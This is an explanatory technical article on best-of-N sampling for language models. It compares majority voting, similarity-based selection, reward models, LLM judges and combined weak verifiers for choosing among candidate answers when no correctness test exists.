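# Best-of-N sampling with imperfect selectors: voting, scoring, filtering and pruning when there are no tests

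## Why many samples need a good way to choose

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same problem N times, and the system submits one of the answers. Researchers call each complete answer a sample or a candidate, and the rule that picks one a selector. Some papers use "best-of-N" only for the selector that submits the candidate a trained scoring model rates highest, but the wider usage is common. OpenAI uses the term in the wider sense for Codex, its coding agent. A post on the company's developer forum, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, quotes the announcement of a "Best-of-N" feature that produces several responses to one task and lets the user "pick the best approach".

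In most of the research, a program chooses which sample to submit. This is easy with a reliable test of correctness, because the system can run the test on every candidate and submit one that passes. Without such a test, the system has to rely on weaker evidence and may submit a wrong answer even when one of the N samples is correct.

### Coverage

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With the temperature setting at zero, the system always takes the most probable token, so asking twice gives much the same answer. With a positive temperature, it picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, and a different token early on can change the rest of the solution. A model that fails a problem on one attempt may therefore solve it on the next.

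Suppose one sample is correct with probability p. If the draws are independent, all N samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.3, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 30% for one sample, 51% for two, 76% for four and 94% for eight. Each further sample adds less than the one before, and the ninth adds under two points. Over a set of problems, coverage is the share for which at least one of the N samples is correct. Papers also call it pass@N or oracle best-of-N, "oracle" because a perfect selector would reach this score. Computing it requires the correct answers.

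### Why average success rates mislead

Using a model's average success rate on a benchmark as p in the formula nearly always overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, solves problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 27% of the time on average. With p = 0.27 and ten samples, the formula gives 96%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the measured success rate of each problem instead and got 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in that set, so taking ten samples adds very little coverage on them.

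*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates the error with an extreme case in which half the problems have p = 0 and the other half have p = 1. Two samples per problem cover exactly half the problems, but using the average p = 1/2 gives a coverage of 3/4. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average p never underestimates coverage. The failure probability (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so its average over problems is at least as large as its value at the average p. The two are equal only when N = 1 or every problem has the same p.

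Uneven difficulty also changes the shape of the curve. If problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2, and the naive formula gives an unsolved share of about one in a thousand after ten samples. The true share is 1/(N + 1), or one in eleven. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single problem, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially with N, which they confirmed for the Pythia family of open models on 128 MATH problems. Averaged over the set, the unsolved share shrinks only as a power law, N^(−b), when enough problems have success rates near zero. The exponent b is small when very hard problems are common. With b = 1/2, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

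More sampling never solves a problem on which the model's success rate is exactly zero. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call these problems blind spots and point out that a finite run cannot distinguish them from very hard ones. So a coverage curve that has gone flat might still rise with more samples.

### The Large Language Monkeys experiment

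*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that coverage and accuracy can differ. The researchers drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from open models on five benchmarks. On three of these (formal proofs, competitive programming and software repair), a proof checker or test suite could check every sample, so higher coverage led directly to a higher score. The other two, MATH and the easier GSM8K set of school word problems, had no such automatic check.

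On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% (126 problems) with 10,000. Three selectors were tested on the same samples. One took the most common final answer, another took the answer that a trained scoring model rated highest, and the third took a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples, and the largest improvement in accuracy between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

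Voting fails because a correct answer that turns up once in a few hundred draws raises coverage but cannot become the most common answer. The scoring model's failure is harder to explain. One possibility was that the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, with no valid reasoning for a scorer to detect. Brown and colleagues checked this by reading 105 written solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the right answer. Over 90% of them followed valid steps, and the share stayed high on problems the model rarely solved. Most of the correct solutions therefore did contain valid reasoning for a scorer to detect, at least on GSM8K, the easier benchmark.

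The experiment may carry less weight now because its models were small by present standards, its selectors were simple, and it used a single scoring model. The gap also depends on the problems. When Bay and Yearick reexamined the same logs, they found that the 8B model had 100% coverage on GSM8K and the vote was 87% accurate. With the 70B model, the vote reached 97%. Better selectors have since closed much more of the gap, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues closed 85% of it on the harder levels of MATH.

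Even so, similar gaps keep appearing on newer models and in different tasks. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies models that must find the right point to click in a screenshot. Across four models, eight samples raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single answer at temperature zero, but submitting the most central of the eight clicks changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points.

### Measuring a selector

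Every selector that submits one of its candidates obeys a simple identity, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use to locate where accuracy goes missing:

accuracy = coverage × (share of covered problems on which the selector picks a correct candidate).

*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) illustrates the problem with the task of predicting which position a particular person takes on an issue. When a prompt made Google's Gemini Flash list several possible answers with probabilities, the list included the right answer 73.2% of the time, but the system chose it in only 34.8% of those cases, little better than picking at random among four options. Another method, which samples similar answers and submits the one most consistent with the rest, included the right answer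 only 33.8% of the time but chose it in 81% of those cases. Overall, the two methods were right about 25% and 27% of the time.

Many selectors contain a verifier, meaning anything that accepts, rejects or scores a single candidate. A verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts has a true-positive rate, the share of correct candidates it accepts, and a false-positive rate, the share of wrong candidates it accepts. A perfect verifier has rates of 100% and 0%, but real ones can fall far short. In Iyengar's analysis of eight language models judging answers to 500 MATH problems, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones.

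With a false-positive rate that high, most of the answers the judge accepts can be wrong. If 30 of 100 samples are correct, the judge accepts about 28 correct answers and 35 wrong ones at those rates, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right 44% of the time. Drawing 1,000 samples would enlarge both groups in the same proportion and leave accuracy at 44%, a limit known as the precision ceiling.

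To compare selectors across tasks, researchers often ask how much of the available gain each one captures. Oracle-gap recovery, in the definition that Sunkaraneni and colleagues give, is

recovery = (accuracy after selection − accuracy of one sample) ÷ (coverage − accuracy of one sample).

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with one sample, eight samples cover 80% of the problems, and the selector reaches 65% accuracy. The selector gains 15 of the 30 points that sampling made available, so its recovery is 50%. Recovery is negative when the selector does worse than a single sample, and it is unstable when coverage barely exceeds single-sample accuracy, because the denominator is then close to zero.

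### Tasks without tests, and what stands in for them

Bay and Yearick name only a few areas with a sound checker: code that comes with a test suite, proofs written for a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a key. But the key to a mathematics benchmark is for grading, and a system answering a new question doesn't have one.

Software tasks can lack a checker for similar reasons. Bug-repair benchmarks grade each candidate with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code, but whoever wrote that test knew the fix. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, reports that attempts to reconstruct such a test from a bug report succeed on roughly a third of real issues or fewer, and do worst when the fault shows only on screen. New features are usually even harder to check, because the existing tests were written for a program without them.

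Prose and translation allow too many good outputs for an answer key to list them all. Brown and colleagues mention creative writing as a case that may need subjective comparison between samples. A proof in ordinary mathematical English needs a reader to check it, unless someone first translates it into a language that a proof checker accepts. An open research question has no known answer to put in a key.

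In all these cases the selector has to work from some stand-in for correctness. Several of the stand-ins use agreement among the candidates:

- Majority voting submits the final answer that occurs most often.
- Execution agreement runs candidate programs on the same inputs and prefers those whose outputs match the most others.
- Patch overlap, the approach of *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), compares proposed code changes by counting exact duplicates and shared edits, without running any tests.

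Others look for evidence about each candidate's quality:

- A reward model is a trained model that gives each candidate a numerical score, and top-score selection submits the highest.
- An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to grade the candidates.
- Pairwise comparison asks a judge which of two candidates is better and combines many such verdicts.
- Generated tests are test inputs, sometimes with expected outputs, that a language model writes and may get wrong.
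- Error counts rank programs by how many faults a compiler or type checker reports.
- Pruning discards weak candidates before the final choice, sometimes while the model is still writing them.

The signals differ in how much compute they need as well as in quality. Yang and colleagues note that a vote needs no further output from the model, while one call to a judge can take as much compute as generating another answer.

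Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared several of these signals on the same candidates, which removes any difference in generation. Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, and hidden official tests determined which were correct. The public tests in the table are the visible examples that come with a problem. They are the closest thing in this comparison to a real test suite, and the other selectors did not use them.

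| Selector | Accuracy | Oracle-gap recovery | Wrong first answers fixed | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, no selection | 72.33% | 0% | – | – |
| Judge from a different model family or size | 74.31% | 17% | 175 | 118 |
| Generated tests | 75.03% | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.83% | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 69% | 235 | 0 |
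| Perfect selector (coverage) | 84.07% | 100% | 339 | 0 |

The judges and the generated tests end up within two points of each other in accuracy, but they treat the first answer very differently. The judges overturned many first answers and were often wrong to do so. The generated tests rarely changed the answer, and when they did, the change was nearly always for the better. If a single-sample system already works tolerably well, that difference may matter more than the small gap in accuracy.

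Hu also ran the comparison on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions where no program can check an answer. All five samples agreed on 87.54% of the questions, and coverage was 3.03 points above the accuracy of the first sample. That left little room for improvement, and the judge from the same model family lowered accuracy by 1.68 points.

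## The case for majority voting

Majority voting takes the least compute of any selector that uses evidence of correctness, since a short program can count the answers. Several valid lines of reasoning usually lead to a problem's one correct answer, while faulty reasoning can go wrong at many points, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If that holds, an answer that many samples share is more likely to be right than one that appears once.

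### How the vote works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N answers at a positive temperature, usually with a prompt that asks for reasoning before the answer.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
3. Normalise the answers, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same.
4. Count how often each answer occurs and submit the most frequent.
5. Break any tie by a fixed rule.

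"Majority" is a loose name for this, because the winner needs only more votes than any rival and may have far fewer than half.

Answer extraction and normalisation can distort the vote count. In *Best-of-∞*, a study of voting with very many samples, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) acknowledge that their normaliser is imperfect on olympiad problems whose answers have several valid forms. For that benchmark, they scored only the questions where at least one of 100 samples matched the key. They also dropped answers that their parser could not read, which helped some of the weaker models. They broke ties at random, while other implementations submit whichever tied answer came first.

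Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) introduced the method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 samples per question from each of four models and compared the majority answer with the single answer each model gave at temperature zero. On the GSM8K school word problems, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The weakest model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most cases, five or ten samples gave most of the gain.

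Two of their side experiments show why counting is useful. In the first, they weighted each vote by the probability PaLM had assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions. The probabilities therefore did little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but the number of solutions that reached the same answer did help. In the second, the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so the vote also provides a rough measure of confidence.

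These models are old, and Komiyama and colleagues left GSM8K out of their experiments because it was too easy for the models they tested. The more lasting question is when the most common answer is correct.

### When the most common answer is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p. Three votes produce the right winner if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

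p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With three votes, the majority is right 64.8% of the time if p = 0.6 (0.216 + 0.432) and 35.2% of the time if p = 0.4 (0.064 + 0.288). With eleven votes, the figures are about 75% and 25%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters pushes the majority towards certainly being right if each voter is right more than half the time, and towards certainly being wrong if each is right less than half the time.

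The theorem assumes independent votes. Separate draws from one model on one problem are independent, but the average success rate across problems is misleading here, as it is for coverage. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest gains nothing from voting. A later section covers how often samples repeat the same mistake.

When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time, the correct answer wins with enough samples. If the model is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, also notes that a model that is right 30% of the time can still win the vote if its errors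 are diverse. The guide says that voting accuracy in general rises steadily with N, which is too strong. In the second example, accuracy falls from 30% with one sample towards zero as N grows.

A correct answer with a narrow lead also needs many votes to win reliably. In the 40–35–25 example, three votes with random tie-breaking pick the correct answer 42.2% of the time, barely better than the 40% from a single sample. The correct answer needs roughly 800 samples to beat the 35% answer with 95% probability.

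Komiyama and colleagues' published per-problem counts show the same pattern in real models. The team drew 85 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and 160 from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Problem | Correct samples | Share correct | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
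| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 | 36 of 85 | 42% | right |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13 | 17 of 85 | 20% | right |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30 | 14 of 85 | 16% | wrong |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 | 48 of 160 | 30% | right |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 22 | 45 of 160 | 28% | wrong |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 28 | 1 of 160 | 1% | wrong |

Whether the correct answer wins a vote depends on how concentrated the wrong answers are. A correct answer won with 20% of the votes on one problem, but another lost with 28% on problem 22, where Phi's most common answer was 60671. Every AIME answer is an integer below 1,000, so a range check during cleaning would have removed 60671, and the correct answer might then have won.

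### The limit as N grows

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of samples N grows, the accuracy of majority voting on a set of problems converges to the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most probable answer. An answer's probability here is the total probability of all lines of reasoning that lead to it. The gap from this limit shrinks exponentially, like c^(−N) for some constant c greater than 1. When the two most probable answers are nearly tied, c is close to 1 and convergence is slow.

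This explains why voting levelled off in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The vote had settled on the model's most common answers, and further samples could only confirm them.

Their second theorem covers weighted voting, in which a reward model scores each sample and the scores of samples with the same answer are added together. The limit has the same form, except that each line of reasoning is weighted by its probability times its score. A good reward model can therefore make a correct answer win when it would lose a plain vote. In the example where a 30% correct answer faces a 45% wrong one, the correct answer wins if its samples score, on average, more than 1.5 times as high as the wrong answer's.

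Wu and colleagues remark informally that weighting raises the limit whenever the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Their experiments consistently favoured weighting, but this condition does not guarantee that weighting helps. Suppose the average scores in the 40–35–25 problem are 0.6 for the correct answer, 0.7 for the first wrong answer and 0.2 for the second. Wrong solutions then average about 0.49, so the condition holds. Yet the correct answer's weighted share is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the first wrong answer's is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, so with enough samples weighted voting picks the wrong answer where majority voting picks the correct one. Whether weighting helps depends on how the reward model scores the particular wrong answer that competes with the correct one.

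### Stopping early and mixing models

Komiyama and colleagues call the limiting accuracy "best-of-∞" and ask how to approach it with fewer samples. They first propose varying the number of samples by problem. If the first three samples agree, a fourth is unlikely to change the result, but a split vote needs more samples.

Their algorithm draws one sample at a time and keeps a tally. After each draw it estimates the probability P that the leading answer really is the model's most common one. The estimate comes from a Bayesian model that reserves a little probability for answers that have not yet appeared, because nobody knows in advance how many different answers a model will produce. The algorithm then computes a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the tally supports the current leader:

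Bayes factor ≈ s × P ÷ (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far. Sampling stops when the factor passes a chosen threshold or when the count reaches a cap, which was 100 in the experiments. A higher threshold means more samples and fewer premature decisions.

With GPT-OSS-20B on 500 MATH problems, the adaptive rule needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of ten fixed samples, and about ten to match that of 100. The reduction in tokens was smaller, because the rule stops early mainly on easy problems, whose solutions are short anyway. The rule detects only whether the vote has settled, so it also stops when the most common answer is wrong.

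The second idea is to combine models. For each sample, the system picks a model at random according to fixed weights, and all the samples go into one vote. A weaker model can help when there are many samples, because the system returns the most common answer in the mixture, but if the system draws only one sample, the best policy is to use the most accurate model every time. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B reaches 90.0% in the limit of infinitely many samples and Phi-4-reasoning reaches 83.3%, but a mixture with 70% of the samples from the first and 30% from the second reaches 93.3%. Phi-4-reasoning gets problem 30 right in 30% of its samples, which is enough for the correct answer to win the mixed vote, and the mixture still solves the problems that only GPT-OSS-20B solves.

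A standard solver can find the best voting weights for a set of problems with known answers. For each problem, the correct answer leads the vote under some combinations of weights, and these combinations form a region with flat sides. The best weights lie where the most regions overlap. Weights that suit one set of problems may not suit another, though. With weights fitted on AIME 2024 and applied to AIME 2025, 106 of 165 three-model mixtures matched or beat their best member, and the other 59 did worse.

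The same paper directly tests whether majority voting, which takes little compute, can compete with selectors that take more. GPT-OSS-20B wrote five answers to each AIME 2025 problem, and every method chose from the same five.

| Selector | Accuracy | Oracle-gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.25% | 0% |
| Best of three reward models | 80.00% | 25% |
| Same model as judge, all five answers at once | 81.25% | 34% |
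| Same model as judge, pairwise comparison | 82.92% | 45% |
| Majority voting | 85.42% | 62% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 91.04% | 100% |

The judge was at a disadvantage because it saw only the last 5,000 characters of each answer's reasoning. Voting also had no clear advantage in other comparisons. With answers from Qwen3-30B, a stronger generator, two reward models scored 89.38% on AIME 2025 and voting scored 88.75%, a difference well within the margin of error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, pairwise judging and voting both scored about 70%. The results support voting as a strong default that takes almost no extra compute, but they don't show that it beats every judge.

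### Voting on every step

Voting on complete solutions fails when the solutions are long, because two samples rarely match in every detail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) avoids this by voting on one small step at a time. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model receives the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returns one move and the resulting position.

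MAKER uses a "first to ahead by k" vote. It keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer, and then the correct answer wins with probability

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where p is the chance that a single sample is right. Suppose p = 0.999. Without voting, a million-step run would contain about a thousand errors. With k = 3 the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in a billion per step, and the whole run succeeds with probability of about 99.9%. The lead that the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a slightly larger k.

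MAKER also discards suspicious samples before voting. If a response exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, the system draws a new one. It doesn't repair malformed answers, as many systems would, because Meyerson and colleagues found that formatting errors often accompany confused reasoning. Responses longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The larger benefit was that fewer steps had two wrong answers in the first two samples, and voting is more likely to fail on those steps.

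With k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, MAKER completed every move without an error. Almost all steps were decided within a few votes, but one needed 18 because the model repeatedly proposed moving disk 13 when the only legal move was to move disk 2. The correct move still won, and extra samples drawn afterwards widened its lead. A wrong answer could conceivably have been more common than the correct one on another step, and then no value of k would have helped.

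The result demonstrates reliable execution more than problem-solving, because the prompt contained the full strategy. The puzzle also splits naturally into tiny steps whose answers can be compared by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues say that on every step the model must be likely to produce the right answer, and no wrong answer may be more likely. They leave open how many real tasks divide into steps that meet this condition. In a preliminary test, a version that also voted on how to split up the problem multiplied five-digit numbers without error.

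### Answers that do not match exactly

Counting votes requires a way to decide whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, and for programs the system can compare what they do when run (covered in the section on running code). But two good summaries of a report will almost never be identical. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) points out that exact matching fails when answers express the same meaning in different words.

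*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) proposed letting the model compare the candidates itself. The system puts them all into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent response "based on majority consensus", and the model returns that response's number. The reasoning is that it is easier to judge which response agrees best with the others than which one is correct.

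The two methods score nearly the same on tasks where an ordinary vote is possible. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, the ordinary vote scored 90.4% on GSM8K and the model's choice scored 90.2%. On MATH the figures were 37.9% and 37.4%. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has no fixed answers to count. On that benchmark, having the model choose raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% at temperature zero to 67.7%.

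The approach loses some of the advantages of voting. It needs an extra call to the model, and all the candidates must fit into one prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from eight to 16, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model's weakness with long prompts and its imperfect counting. The method also returns a single choice without a tally, so it gives no measure of confidence.

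Minimum Bayes risk selection keeps the arithmetic and replaces exact matching with a similarity score. The system compares every pair of candidates and submits the one with the highest average similarity to the rest:

chosen answer = the candidate y′ that maximises (1/N) × Σ G(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all the samples y, and G measures how similar two texts are, for example by the words they share. The name comes from decision theory, where the "risk" of an answer is its expected error. If the other samples stand in for the truth, the answer most similar to them has the lowest expected error.

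Suppose text A is 0.6 similar to both B and C, B and C are 0.3 similar to each other, and D is 0.1 similar to all three. A's average similarity to the other three texts is 0.43, compared with 0.33 for B and C and 0.1 for D, so A wins even though no two texts are identical. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the medoid, the most central point in the set. Submitting the most central click follows the same principle, though it did little for the screenshot models in *ScaleDiag*.

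Majority voting is a special case of this rule. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that if G equals 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the formula counts votes. Under the general rule, the samples that vote need not be the candidates, so a system can let a broad set of samples vote on a smaller set of promising candidates. It can also weight the votes. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) makes each sample's weight grow exponentially with its reward score, with one setting to control how steeply. That setting ranges from counting all votes equally to counting only the top-scoring sample's vote, which amounts to top-score selection.

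The choice of G matters a great deal because the selected text is the one most central according to G, and so it reflects G's biases. Bertsch and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which one common word-overlap measure favoured short sentences and a learned measure let through more errors in names and numbers.

### Limits that proponents accept

Supporters of voting acknowledge that a central or popular answer need not be the best one. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, the candidates included the correct answer on 57.2% of MATH problems, but the vote selected it on only 37.9%. Chen and colleagues call this a notable gap and suggest more specific instructions as one way to narrow it. When they asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, overlap with expert-written summaries of government reports rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard word-matching score.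 The gain came from adding a quality criterion, which a pure vote lacks.

GPT-OSS-20B produced at least one correct answer on 29 of the 30 AIME problems, and its most common answer was right on 27. Phi-4-reasoning also produced at least one correct answer on 29, but its most common answer was right on only 25. On three of the four problems where Phi produced a correct answer but the vote failed, at most five of the 160 samples were correct, too few for majority voting to succeed however many samples were drawn.

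## The case for scoring candidates with verifiers and judges

Voting almost never selects an answer that the model rarely gives, but a selector that reads and scores each candidate can. On one problem from AIME 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the answer 1 in 124 of 200 samples and the correct answer, 601, in only one. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had the same model check every solution 50 times. The correct solution passed 49 of 50 checks, while no solution with the answer 1 passed more than 18.

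The problem also shows why checking an answer can be easier than finding one. It asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers add up to 300 and satisfy the equation a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. Counting them requires the algebraic insight that at least one of the three numbers must be 100. But (100, 100, 100) and (0, 100, 200) both meet the conditions, which is enough to refute the answer 1.

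### Reward models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, built their selector on the expectation that checking is easier. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes. Further passes make its samples less varied.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one correct or wrong by its final answer alone.
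3. Train a second model to read a problem and a solution and predict the probability that the solution is correct.
4. On a new problem, draw 100 solutions, score them all and submit the one with the highest score.

The verifier makes a prediction after every token of the solution. This is harder to learn than a single prediction at the end, but it gave better results, possibly because it trains the model to follow the reasoning throughout. With enough training problems, the method improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. With too few, it didn't help, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the verifier memorising the training answers. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell, as discussed in a later section.

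Labelling by final answer needs no human graders, but it counts a flawed solution as good if it reaches the right answer by luck. *V-STaR* (2024) calls verifiers trained this way outcome-supervised reward models. Other reward models learn from pairs of responses to score the better one higher. This training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a 3 from one model may mean something quite different from a 3 from another.

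### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A language model can also check a solution by working through it in writing before it gives a verdict. This needs no special training, only a prompt, and the system can repeat the check as often as it likes. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write the solutions and to check them:

1. Draw 200 solutions at a high temperature.
2. Check each solution 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and answers yes or no. The solution's score is its share of yes verdicts.
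3. If the three best solutions score within five points of one another and disagree on the final answer, compare them in pairs. The model finds the places where two solutions diverge and decides which is right at each. It does this 100 times per pair, and the solution that wins the most pairings is submitted.

The rewriting step makes loosely written reasoning easier to check. In a test of 120 solutions to only six AIME problems, the model misjudged 11% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones without rewriting, and 7% of each with it.

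The table gives the number of problems solved. Two of the sets come from LiveBench, a benchmark that includes mathematics and logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | One sample | Majority voting | Repeated checking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

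Repeated checking recovered between 46% and 70% of the oracle gap, and voting between 16% and 49%. Each figure comes from a single run, and 15 AIME problems are too few for precise comparisons. However, the difference between the two methods is large on the 140 logic puzzles.

On MATH, the improvement over voting came entirely from the pairwise comparisons. Without them, selecting by repeated checking gave 457 correct answers, three fewer than the vote. The three best solutions to a problem scored nearly 90% on average, so the scores did little to separate them.

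Zhao and colleagues found that the checker's accuracy rose with the number of samples, even though more candidates gave it more chances to accept a wrong one. They measured this on problems that the vote had not solved but where at least one sample was correct. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well written, and therefore easier to recognise.

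Checking 200 solutions 50 times each, at about 13,000 tokens per check, took 130 million tokens, or roughly $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding the weakest solutions after ten preliminary checks each reduced this to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker brought it down to $12. With Flash checking Pro's solutions, the system still solved more problems than voting on AIME (7 to 4) and the logic puzzles (84 to 75), but slightly fewer on MATH (456 to 460).

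The quality of the checks depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Zhao and colleagues collected cases that their own system had struggled with and asked other models, in a plain prompt, to judge whether the solutions were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong solutions, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 69%. Current models are much stronger, but the result shows that being good at solving problems does not guarantee that a model is good at checking them.

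### Combining weak verifiers

Repeated checking by one model can also fail to help. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers per question from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks: MATH, a subset of GPQA and two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. A self-verification baseline scored within one point of a single sample on all four.

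Their own system, Weaver, combines 33 open reward models and LLM judges. These verifiers vary so much in quality that a plain average can be worse than one good verifier. Averaging the ten reward models ranked highest on a public leaderboard gave 69.1% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the top-ranked one alone. Weaver therefore gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers and estimates their accuracy with almost no labelled answers.

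The estimate relies on how often verifiers agree with one another. Suppose that half the candidates are correct, and that verifiers make independent mistakes, equally often on correct and wrong candidates. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If verifiers A and B agree on 74% of candidates, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three equations give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for A, B and C. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The same agreement rates would fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the method must assume most verifiers do better than chance.

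Bayes' rule then combines the verdicts. If A accepts a candidate while B and C reject it, the odds that it is correct are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.96 to 1. This is a probability of 49%, although a simple majority vote would reject the candidate.

Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation, with separate true-positive and false-positive rates for each verifier, and fits all the pairs at once. It first prepares the scores in three steps:

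1. Rescale every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Turn each score into accept or reject, with thresholds set on about five to ten labelled questions.
3. Drop verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing. In one experiment, this raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

| Selector, with 100 samples | Average accuracy | Oracle-gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, no selection | 68.4% | 0% |
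| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 91.9% | 100% |

Weaver's gain over voting was largest on GPQA, where accuracy rose from 47.4% to 72.1%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they measured difficulty from the true answers, which a deployed system would lack. An ablation with one set of weights for all questions still averaged 85.8%, well above voting.

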